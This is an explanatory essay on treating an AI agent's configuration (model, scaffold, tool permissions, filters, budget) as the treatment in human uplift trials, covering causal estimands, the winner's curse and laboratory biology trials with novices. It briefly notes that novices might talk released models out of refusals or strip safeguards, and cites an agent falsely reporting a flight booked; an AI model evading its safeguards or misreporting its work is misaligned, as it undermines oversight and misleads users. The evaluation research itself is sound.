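# Tool access and scaffold choice as experimental variables in studies of human uplift from AI agents

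## What participants receive when a study gives them an AI agent

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers usually run one as a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, and score what each person produces. One arm works with the AI system, and a control arm does the same task with a stated alternative, commonly internet search. Uplift is the change in performance that access to the AI causes, compared with that alternative. Because uplift can be zero or negative, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which draws on interviews with 16 people who have run such studies.

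*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares competing uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI safety institute associates uplift studies with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

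Much of the interest in human uplift comes from people who have to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the commitments that depend on uplift in some form. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices meaningful extra help towards biological threats, Anthropic whether its models significantly help individuals to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google whether its models assist major cyberattacks. Human uplift studies are also among the evaluations that model providers can use to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts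 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Studies include a control arm because a novice who completes a task with AI might have completed it with a search engine and a few hours. They assign participants at random because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so a control arm with "basic internet access" may be getting some of the treatment.

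All this is familiar from trials of drugs or teaching methods. The difficulty with agents is specifying what the AI arm received.

### One request, two systems

Suppose a participant has a file with two years of daily water temperatures from six ponds, and types "analyse this data file and write a report".

A participant given a plain chat assistant has to transfer everything between the model and the computer by hand. The model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. If the task is to analyze readings from several ponds, the participant gets advice to remove the blank rows, average the readings by month and plot the ponds together, and perhaps a short Python script. The participant then has to install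 Python, save the script and run it. If the script fails because two of the ponds have their dates in a different format, the participant copies the error message into the chat, runs the corrected script, and pastes the numbers into a document.

In an agent, software does the carrying. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the company's documentation for developers, sets out the cycle. The software sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. For the pond data a run might go like this:

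1. The model requests the first lines of the file, and the software returns them.
2. The model writes a script for monthly averages and requests its execution. The error about dates comes back.
3. A corrected script runs and returns a table.
4. Another script draws a chart and saves it in the folder.
5. The model requests a new document and supplies the text of the report.
6. The model replies with text alone, saying where the report is. Since this reply contains no tool call, the loop ends.

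The participant typed one sentence.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results until it stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, the loop, the memory, the tool interface and the limits. Many writers call this software a harness. Some use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the machinery that runs the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) considers this distinction but rejects it, because running software keeps reassembling the instructions, so the two can't be kept separate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

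The scaffold probably affects how a model behaves, even where it looks thin. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, so a model may behave differently in software it has not encountered before. It also notes that scaffolds tend to get simpler as models improve, because the models begin to do on their own what the software used to arrange.

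In step 2 of the pond example, the model requested that a script be run but did not run it, a distinction that matters a good deal for experiments. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), explains that the harness can carry out, repair or reject an action the model proposes. Tool permission determines what the agent may do, such as run code, browse the web, read and write files, or call outside services, and whether a person must approve first. If running the script is forbidden, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In the pond example, the agent would probably put the script in the chat window with a note on how to run it, which makes it an adviser again for that step.

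An agent's permissions are also different from its sandbox, the technical boundary around it. Gertler and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent that works in a browser. The sandbox limits the agent to certain web domains and one project folder, and prevents it from executing downloaded files. Within those limits, the agent can search and read freely, but it needs the user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form. If a trial report says only that "participants' agents had web access", readers can't tell what the sandbox allowed or which actions needed approval.

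### The parts of a configuration

The configuration is the full treatment participants receive, including the model version, scaffold, tool permissions, safety filters and budget. It also includes what participants see on the screen, since two people can have the same agent but very different views of it. Paskov and colleagues likewise count system prompts, safety filters and plugins as part of the intervention in an uplift study. The last column below gives plausible effects rather than findings.

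| Part | What it settles | What a change could do to a novice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model produces the replies | A newer version could solve a step where the older one left the novice stuck, or refuse a request the older one answered. |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the participant's first message | An instruction to ask clarifying questions could rescue a vague request. |
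| Loop and memory | When the software calls the model again, when it stops, and what it carries forward | Weak memory could lose a requirement that the novice stated an hour earlier. |
| Code execution | Whether the agent can run programs | Without it, the novice has to run and debug the script. |
| Browsing | Whether the agent can search and open web pages | Without it, the novice has to find recent information and judge which of it to trust. |
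| File system | Which files the agent can read, change or create | Read-only access would leave the novice to assemble the final document by hand. |
| Outside services | Connections to databases, specialist programs or accounts | A connected database could replace a search that the novice would not know how to phrase. |
| Safety filters | Which requests and outputs the provider blocks | A stricter filter could halt the work midway, with the novice unable to finish alone. |
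| Token and time budget | How much text the model may process (in word fragments, or tokens), how many steps it may take, and how long the participant has | A low cap could end the run before the agent has tested its own work. |
| Interface | What the participant sees and can interrupt | A display of each action could let the novice catch a mistake early. |

Some of these parts, such as memory, are easy to overlook because nobody on the research team sets them by hand. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run fills it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the accumulated text after every tool result and compresses it if it has passed a threshold. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that this kind of compression can drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and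 advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. An experienced user will do that, but a novice in a four-hour session has no reason to know that the file exists.

A budget limit can also weaken an agent without the participant knowing. In the worked example in *How the agent loop works*, an agent repairs failing software in three rounds of tool use. A cap of two rounds would have stopped it before it made the edit, and the participant would have seen an agent that examined the problem but did not fix it. Anthropic's software does not cap rounds or spending by default, so a research team that adds a cap to control costs has changed the treatment.

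The interface complicates the comparison between arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the screens identical except for the AI assistance, with a placeholder for the AI if necessary, so that the effects of a better layout aren't attributed to the model. This is reasonable for a chat box, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for an agent, because the approval dialogs, the running list of actions and the files that appear in the folder are all part of how the assistance reaches the person.

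The parts also depend on one another. Permission to run code is less useful when the sandbox blocks the download of a library the script needs, and browsing is less useful when the agent can't save what it finds. So a yes-or-no list of tools only partly describes what a participant had.

### Being advised and having work done

Producing the pond report involves cleaning the dates, computing the averages, drawing the chart, interpreting it and writing it up. A chat assistant can advise the novice on all of these tasks, but even if the advice is excellent, the novice still has to carry out most of them. Advice helps only as far as the person can act on it. "Parse the date column" is a correct instruction but close to useless to someone who has never opened a terminal. An agent with permission to run code and write files takes over nearly all of the tasks, leaving the novice to state the request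 and judge the result.

Agents matter so much for studies of people with little skill mainly because they can carry out steps the person can't. An expert with an agent may save time on work they could have done anyway, but a novice may get past a step that would otherwise have kept them from finishing the task. The agent's permissions determine which steps are left to the person, so they can determine whether the person finishes at all. If part of a task is physical, such as work at a laboratory bench, a software agent without laboratory equipment can't take it over, and the participant is back to following advice for that part.

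More permissions may not always mean a higher score, because skill at using AI also matters. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert from an AI company who expected complete newcomers to AI to show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. An agent removes some of that burden. Anthropic, for example, tells users to give its coding agent context and direction and let it choose the files and commands. But in the agent's manual mode, users must also approve file edits and shell commands, apart from any commands they have chosen to trust in advance. A novice who can't read a command has to approve it blindly or risk refusing something harmless that the task needs.

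An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what it has done. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A participant who receives a finished report might miss a monthly average of 60 degrees that they might have noticed while working through the pond data by hand. That participant could do worse with the agent than with the chat assistant.

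When the agent does nearly all the work, it is also unclear whose performance the study measured. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. If it scores as well alone as it does with a participant, the participant was mostly passing its work along. This should not reassure anyone worried about misuse, since a person who hands in the agent's work has still completed the task. But the result is then mainly a measure of the agent, and the agent's permissions matter more because they determine how much of the work it could do.

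### Two questions about the treatment

A trial typically fixes one configuration for its AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating the result of a single study as information about that configuration and not about AI in general. Suppose the novices with the pond data do badly and their agent could not run code. The cause may be a weak model or the model's inability to test its script, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Such a study can understate uplift, because outside it a determined person can switch to another scaffold, connect another tool or pay for a longer run. A study can also overstate uplift if the research team supplies expert prompts and a generous budget that few novices would put together. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to specify such factors in advance (tool use, agent software, computing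 effort, practice with the model) and to vary them where they can.

The configuration can also change during a study, which can reduce what researchers call intervention fidelity, the match between the specified treatment and the delivered one. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues reported that providers often change models, filters or tools without notice. Even a small, well-documented change can affect what participants receive. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic's coding agent opens its interactive terminal sessions in a mode where an automatic check blocks risky actions and lets most others through without asking the user. Before that version, only certain subscription plans started this way. Two participants who enrolled a week apart, on either side of that update, could have the same model and instructions but see very different numbers of approval dialogs. The usual precaution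 of pinning the model version for the length of the study would not have prevented this, because the change was in the scaffold.

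## What an uplift estimate means when the treatment is a configuration

Two participants who see different approval dialogs have received different treatments, even if both count as "AI access" in the trial report. Statisticians use the potential-outcomes framework to work out what an average over such participants estimates. The framework defines a causal effect by comparing what would happen to the same person under different conditions.

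Take one person and one task with a score. Let Y(c) be the score this person would get with configuration c, and Y(0) the score the same person would get in the control arm, say with a search engine and no agent. A trial only ever reveals one of the two, since nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice. So researchers compare averages instead. Writing E for the average over a population, the uplift from configuration c is

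U(c) = E[Y(c)] − E[Y(0)].

In a randomised trial, the difference between the two arms' mean scores estimates U(c).

Here Y(c) is the score of a person who gets access to c, whether or not they use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this "intention-to-treat" analysis as the main one. A novice who gives up on the agent after ten minutes and works by hand still counts in the AI arm. The trial therefore estimates the effect of offering an agent, which can be much smaller than the effect of using one if many people give up. For this reason, the guidelines suggest a second analysis that estimates the effect among people who use the AI when they have it.

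### Hidden versions of "AI access"

The formula only makes sense if Y(c) is a single number for each person. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, trace this requirement to the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). SUTVA requires that one person's result does not depend on which treatment other people received, and that no treatment comes in several versions that could lead to different results. In their example, if a patient would recover under one surgeon but not another, the patient's outcome with surgery has no definite value unless the surgeon is specified.

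*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that people need not receive identical exposures, as long as the variation doesn't meaningfully alter the effect. Versions of an AI agent that differ only in the colour of the chat window presumably have the same effect, but permission to run code changes it, at least for a novice with two years of pond temperatures to analyse.

Suppose researchers tell a trial's AI arm to use whatever AI products they like on their own laptops. One participant has a free chat assistant, another pays for a plan that can run code, and another has a coding agent with access to the whole disk. The same novice might score 35 with the chat assistant and 60 with the coding agent, so that novice has no single score under "AI access". If the researchers did not record which product each participant had, nobody can separate these versions of the treatment afterwards.

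VanderWeele and Hernan prove that, under random assignment, the ordinary difference in means in such a trial still estimates the effect of a policy. The policy gives everyone AI access, with each person getting whichever version they would have ended up with, and is compared with putting everyone in the control arm. This holds even if the researchers don't know the versions. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) calls the estimated effect a "version-mixed" average effect.

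Paskov and colleagues count it as a threat to internal validity when participants have materially different configurations at the same time. This is mostly compatible with estimating the average effect of the mixture, but that estimate doesn't support the claim most readers want, such as "this agent adds 20 points". VanderWeele and Hernan warn that when a treatment has several versions, even "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous, because its meaning depends on the policies for assigning versions at the time. For example, if more people owned a coding agent, the measured uplift could rise without any improvement in the models.

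Researchers can't estimate the effect of code execution just by comparing people in the AI arm who had it with those who didn't. Random assignment determined who got AI access, but not who got which tools. People with paid plans are probably more experienced, so their higher scores would reflect both the tools and the experience. Adjusting for experience works only if the team measured it, along with anything else that affects both a person's tools and their score.

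The control arm can have versions too, as when some participants' search engines show AI answers. Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Causal inference with two versions of treatment* (2017), which studied whether high school football harms memory in later life. Some of the men who had not played football had played a non-collision sport such as baseball, and others had played no sport. They propose reporting the usual confidence interval for a single effect and adding a second interval designed to contain both effects if the two versions differ, which doesn't reduce the statistical power of the main comparison. A trial team could do the same with its control arm, but only if it knew which participants had seen AI answers.

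Hasegawa and colleagues also distinguish versions of a treatment from competing treatments. Branded Advil and generic ibuprofen are versions of one treatment, so an investigator hopes the difference between them is irrelevant and would like some reassurance that it is. Ibuprofen and aspirin are competing treatments, which investigators compare on purpose. Agents with and without code execution are probably closer to competing treatments, although they often share a label as if they were versions of one.

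*Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data* (2026) notes that the studies in a meta-analysis may each have evaluated a different version of the treatment. An average uplift across five studies that each used a different scaffold may not describe any configuration that a person could use.

### Four quantities called uplift

Once the configuration c is explicit, "the uplift from AI" covers several estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.

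The simplest estimand is U(c₀), the uplift under one fixed configuration, c₀, that the research team set up and gave to everyone in the AI arm.

Researchers can also let participants choose their configuration. If C is the configuration a person would pick from those on offer, the uplift is E[Y(C)] − E[Y(0)]. Since C differs from person to person, this uplift reflects both the tools and people's judgement about them. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) analyses a similar arm in cancer trials, where an algorithm picks each patient's drug from genomic data, and treats the whole arm as one treatment with many versions. In an uplift study, the participants make the choice themselves and may choose badly.

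Choosing a treatment can also have a different effect from being given it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of breastfeeding: mothers who choose to start may breastfeed for longer, or in a different way, than mothers who are assigned to start. Likewise, a person who picks a coding agent because it is familiar may do better with it than a person who finds it on a study laptop. Researchers therefore can't always calculate uplift under free choice from the results of fixed arms.

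Uplift under the mix of configurations that real users have is a weighted average, Σ p(c)U(c), where p(c) is the share of real users who have configuration c and U(c) is the uplift under that configuration. VanderWeele and Hernan derive effects like this, where each person's version of the treatment is drawn from a prespecified distribution. In one variant, it is drawn from the distribution among people with the same background characteristics. This seems the better choice for agents, since software engineers and biology students have different tools. The shares can come from outside the trial, such as from a provider's usage data. If users later move from chat assistants to agents, researchers can update the weights without recruiting new participants, as long as they trust the old estimates of each U(c).

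Finally, uplift under the best available configuration is the maximum of U(c) over S, the set of configurations that the people of interest could obtain. Much of the disagreement about uplift studies is about what to include in S.

| Uplift under | Question for a developer | Question for a regulator | Question for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed configuration | Does this product, set up this way, help novices with the task? | Did the product cross the threshold in the form the developer tested? | What did one known setup add at one date? |
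| The configuration people choose | How much do customers gain when they set up the tools themselves? | What happens if people can combine whatever is on the market? | How much could uplift rise if people chose better? |
| The mix real users have | How much does the product help the average customer today? | How much has the public's ability changed so far? | What happens to average uplift as users move to agents? |
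| The best available configuration | Could somebody pass the safety threshold after release? | How capable could a determined misuser become? | What might ordinary users reach once good setups spread? |

Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert who complained that people often conflate two of these questions. The first is how good people are at using AI for a task now. The second, which safety teams usually care about, is how well people would perform if a developer released the model and users became much better with AI over the next few years. A trial of today's mix answers only the first.

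An estimand has to fix more than the configuration. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans, on paper only, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They measured uplift separately for using a model to write a plan from scratch and for using it to revise a finished plan. In at least one of the four domains, the two uses showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

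### Why a single configuration understates what people could do

Suppose c₀ belongs to S. The maximum of a list is at least as large as any entry in it, so

max U(c) over all c in S ≥ U(c₀).

The control average is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The two sides are equal only if no configuration in S beats the one the team picked. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of U(c₀) more precise, but it would not narrow the gap between U(c₀) and the maximum.

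In this invented example, novices write the pond report, and graders score it out of 100. Half of the novices are careful readers who check everything the agent proposes, and the other half are not.

| Condition (invented figures) | Careful readers | Other novices | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: web search | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| A: chat assistant | 40 | 36 | 38 | 8 |
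| B: agent that runs code and writes files without asking | 48 | 56 | 52 | 22 |
| C: the same agent with browsing, which asks for approval at every step | 58 | 32 | 45 | 15 |

A trial that gives everyone the chat assistant (configuration A) finds an uplift of 8 points. Configuration B gives 22 points, the most of the three, and C gives 15. Using the trial to estimate what novices could do with existing tools therefore gives a figure 14 points too low. If 70% of real users have A, 20% have B and 10% have C, and which one they have is unrelated to how carefully they read, uplift under the real mix is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 22 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.5 points.

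Uplift under free choice depends on how well people choose. If every careful reader picked C and everyone else picked B, the uplifts would be 28 and 26 points, for an average of 27, compared with 22 from giving everyone the best single configuration. Choosing the best configuration for each person can't do worse on average than choosing one for everyone (E[max Y(c)] ≥ max E[Y(c)]). A trial that finds the best configuration for the group as a whole may therefore understate what people could achieve with good individual advice. But if half of the people in each group picked the chat assistant because they already knew it, and the rest picked what suited them, uplift under free choice would be the average of 8 and 27, or 17.5.

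### Picking the best of several noisy results

Testing several configurations and reporting the largest uplift tends to overestimate the uplift from the selected configuration. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) explain in *Inference on Winners* that people are more likely to select an option when they have overestimated it. They call the resulting bias the winner's curse.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the mathematics for two treatments. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true means and m₁ and m₂ unbiased estimates of them. Because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

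E[max(m₁, m₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂).

The bias can be large. Suppose three configurations all have a true uplift of 15 points, and each AI arm's average has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5 points. The largest of the three estimated uplifts will then average about 19.2 points. With ten such configurations, it will average about 22.7. Noise in a shared control arm shifts all the estimates together, so it doesn't add to this bias. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the problem is especially bad when there are many close competitors. A study of ten slightly different scaffolds could easily have many.

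The relevant error depends on how the researchers use the estimate. In the invented example, the true uplift is 22 for B, the maximum, and 15 for C. Suppose that chance gives C an estimate of 25 and B only 20, so the team reports C at 25. This overstates the true maximum by 3 points, an error that Berman and colleagues call the global winner's curse. As a prediction of C's uplift for new users, the estimate is 10 points too high, which they call the selective winner's curse. A team that adopts C also gives up the 7 points by which B is better. Berman and colleagues call this loss regret, and it always equals the selective error minus the global one.

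No bias correction did best in all of the simulations Berman and colleagues ran. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner in one part of the data and estimates its effect in another, did best when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed a lot. Correcting for bias can also make an estimate noisier, sometimes too noisy to show whether the winner beats the control.

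A trial of one configuration probably underestimates the maximum uplift, while the highest estimate from a trial of several probably overestimates it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Larger arms reduce the winner's curse, the bias from selecting the highest of several noisy estimates, but not the shortfall from testing a single weak configuration. Testing more configurations reduces that shortfall, but without more participants it makes each estimate noisier and so worsens the selection bias.

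### When researchers supply too much

The proof of understatement assumed that c₀ belongs to S. If researchers give novices a configuration they could not have obtained themselves, U(c₀) can be higher than the uplift from every configuration in S. In that case, an estimate from a single fixed configuration overstates what is possible. For example, a team might use a scaffold that took its engineers months to build, or persuade a provider to switch off safety filters for the study.

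The Amazon-led trial by Gupta and colleagues shows how much the tested version of a model can matter. They tested a pre-release model against a control arm with ordinary internet search, and only the radiological domain met their criteria for material uplift. The developers then added training data aimed at the problem and updated the content moderation system, and in follow-up tests the mitigated model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Both results can be correct because they concern different configurations. Gupta and colleagues therefore present the original finding as evidence for decisions about safeguards, not as a description of the model that users get.

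Whether a filter-free model belongs in S depends partly on whether novices can talk the released model out of its refusals, or download it and strip its safeguards. If they can, a test without filters may be close to what they could get; otherwise, it overstates their uplift.

### The strongest configuration or a realistic one

People who want trials to use the strongest configuration worry most about missing a danger. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, which careful prompts and external tools can raise after training. MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on catastrophic AI risks, argued in comments on draft US guidance that current elicitation methods are so uncertain that the risks of underestimating a powerful model could outweigh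 the benefits of releasing it.

A determined misuser can also keep trying configurations after the trial ends, and needs only one that works. They may not have to build it themselves, since one capable person can package a good scaffold for thousands of novices to download.

One objection to testing the strongest configuration is that the trial may mostly measure the research team's skill. If engineers spend weeks tuning an agent for the exact task, a high score is weak evidence about what a novice could do alone with commercially available tools. A regulator who relies on that score could hold back a useful model over uplift that nobody would get. Advocates of the strongest configuration can reply that people may die if a real danger is missed, which is worse than the time and money lost to a false alarm. I expect many people would accept that argument for mass-casualty weapons, but it is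 much less persuasive for a trial about phishing emails.

The case for a realistic configuration is that decision-makers want to know what will probably happen when particular people get the model. Gupta and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that evaluations should mimic the expected context of use. They followed it by recruiting people with limited scientific training and giving each scenario a fixed budget. A result from such a trial is easier to weigh against a model's benefits, because both concern plausible use.

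A trial's setup may stop being realistic while people still use its result. For example, a setup that only experts use today may be the default in a product next year. A developer who would prefer a low uplift estimate can also give participants a weak agent and call it realistic. Outsiders will struggle to object unless the developer explains which people it had in mind and what they could obtain.

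According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model and matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Together, these requirements amount to finding the most a model can do in any configuration that a specified misuser could obtain. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also covers cases where one model has versions with different tools and safeguards. Its risk assessment includes the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, as well as versions in wide use.

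IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended considering both a system's absolute capabilities and its capabilities given particular scaffolding and tools. For an uplift study, this could mean giving one arm a realistic configuration and another the strongest the team can assemble. If both results fall clearly on the same side of a safety threshold, the choice of configuration makes little difference to the decision. If the threshold lies between them, the regulator has to decide whose uplift matters, and how much money, time and expert help those people are likely to have.

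## Trials with novices in biology

Much of the debate over whose uplift matters concerns novices in biology, and several teams have measured how AI affects their performance. The results range from no clear effect to a fourfold gain in accuracy. Some trials took place in a laboratory and others entirely on a computer, which probably explains much of the range. The AI arms also had different models, interfaces and tools across trials, and no trial compared one set of tools with another.

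### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of the laboratory trials, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. The team randomly assigned 77 to an AI arm and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a person would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials, chosen so that the products of the tasks did not fit together.

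Participants got a goal for each task, such as keeping cells alive over several generations, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a procedure, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which arm each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI arm managed all three (5.2%), against five in the internet arm (6.6%). The success rates for each task come from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

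| Task | AI arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant across all 153 participants, although the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI arm succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet arm, and this difference is significant.

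So few people finished that the trial had little statistical power on its main outcome. Hong and colleagues therefore added an unplanned Bayesian analysis that pools all five tasks. They estimate that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit seems most likely. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. People in that arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

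### What the AI arm could use

The AI arm had everything the internet arm had, plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants could use them only during sessions, through a web page on a Chromebook that the study supplied along with a smartphone. Firewalls blocked other companies' models, email and messaging. In the internet arm, they also blocked AI answers in search results.

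Participants could switch between models or use several at once, so the trial estimates uplift when they choose freely among the available models, not when they use one fixed configuration.

Hong and colleagues are less clear about which tools came with the models. Their tables list the permitted websites and model families, but not tools. They don't specify whether participants could have a model search the web, run code or carry out a long research task by itself. Participants could upload images, since the team counted them, and the training everyone received before randomisation covered image and document features. The vendors' ordinary chat products often included web search and code execution by mid-2025, so some participants may have used both without anyone reporting it. Participants seem much less likely to have used a coding agent with access to a folder on their own computer, since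 they reached the models through a browser on a restricted Chromebook.

Some participants did not use even the features they certainly had. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious thing to show a model when a dish of cells looks wrong. The true share may be lower, because the count omits uploads to Claude. The team could not export files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens in the trial.

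Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. People who used them more did not do significantly better, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. This is weak evidence about tools, however, because the team could analyze only the task of growing cells, which is mostly manual work. Too few people succeeded at the later tasks to include them. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

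Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm lowered their estimate of how much the models were helping, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. For a skill such as keeping a sample sterile, a video of somebody doing it may be better than text, however good the model that wrote it.

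Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of what happens when people add scaffolding and tools to the models, such as friendlier interfaces or software that automates laboratory workflows. They also mention Biomni, a biomedical agent that became available after the trial and, they say, makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors adds that many participants may take time to learn to use AI well, and that other developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. Both delays would make a trial understate what people could eventually do.

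Participants may have had one advantage over the public, because they used the models with the classifiers off. A novice outside the trial might have hit refusals that no participant saw. This difference would, if anything, have raised uplift, so it can't explain why the trial found little, but a shortage of tools or of skill in using them could.

### A wrong choice made on a computer

Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, where participants needed them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chat transcripts and the participants' notebooks to find out how much these errors had mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

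Before starting lab work in the cloning task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied bank and a suitable method for joining them. This step was purely computational because the team had supplied all the sequences. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have planned correctly and then failed at the bench. That fits a common view in biosecurity that novices are held back mainly by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice.

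But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to recode each person by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination of fragments, and four more had used the right fragments with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implies.

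If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the arm. The actual completion rate was 16%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. This rough estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The internet arm faced the same choice, and some of its members may have failed for the same reason.

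Even so, the configuration looks more important after the recount, because an agent could take over a choice that a person makes on a computer.

### Better models or better tools

Newer models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues tested 2026 models against the errors in the old transcripts and found that the newer models no longer made several of the consequential ones. Where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong fragments and method, a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. The older models also did much worse with low-quality prompts. This difference may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs.

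A test like this measures the quality of advice but not how well a person acts on it. Someone who gets a better first answer will ask different follow-up questions, and may still pick up the wrong tube. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly conclude only that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. The size of that uplift will be unknown until someone runs such a trial.

There is a fair case that better tools could have fixed the step in 2025 with the same models, though no one has tested this. A language model processes a DNA sequence as chunks of text and easily makes mistakes with long strings, while a short program can easily compare them letter by letter. The bank held only 17 fragments, which makes 136 possible pairs, and a program could check every pair against the target in moments. An agent with permission to read the sequence files and run code might have written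 and run such a program, then reported the answer. The participant would only have had to supply the files.

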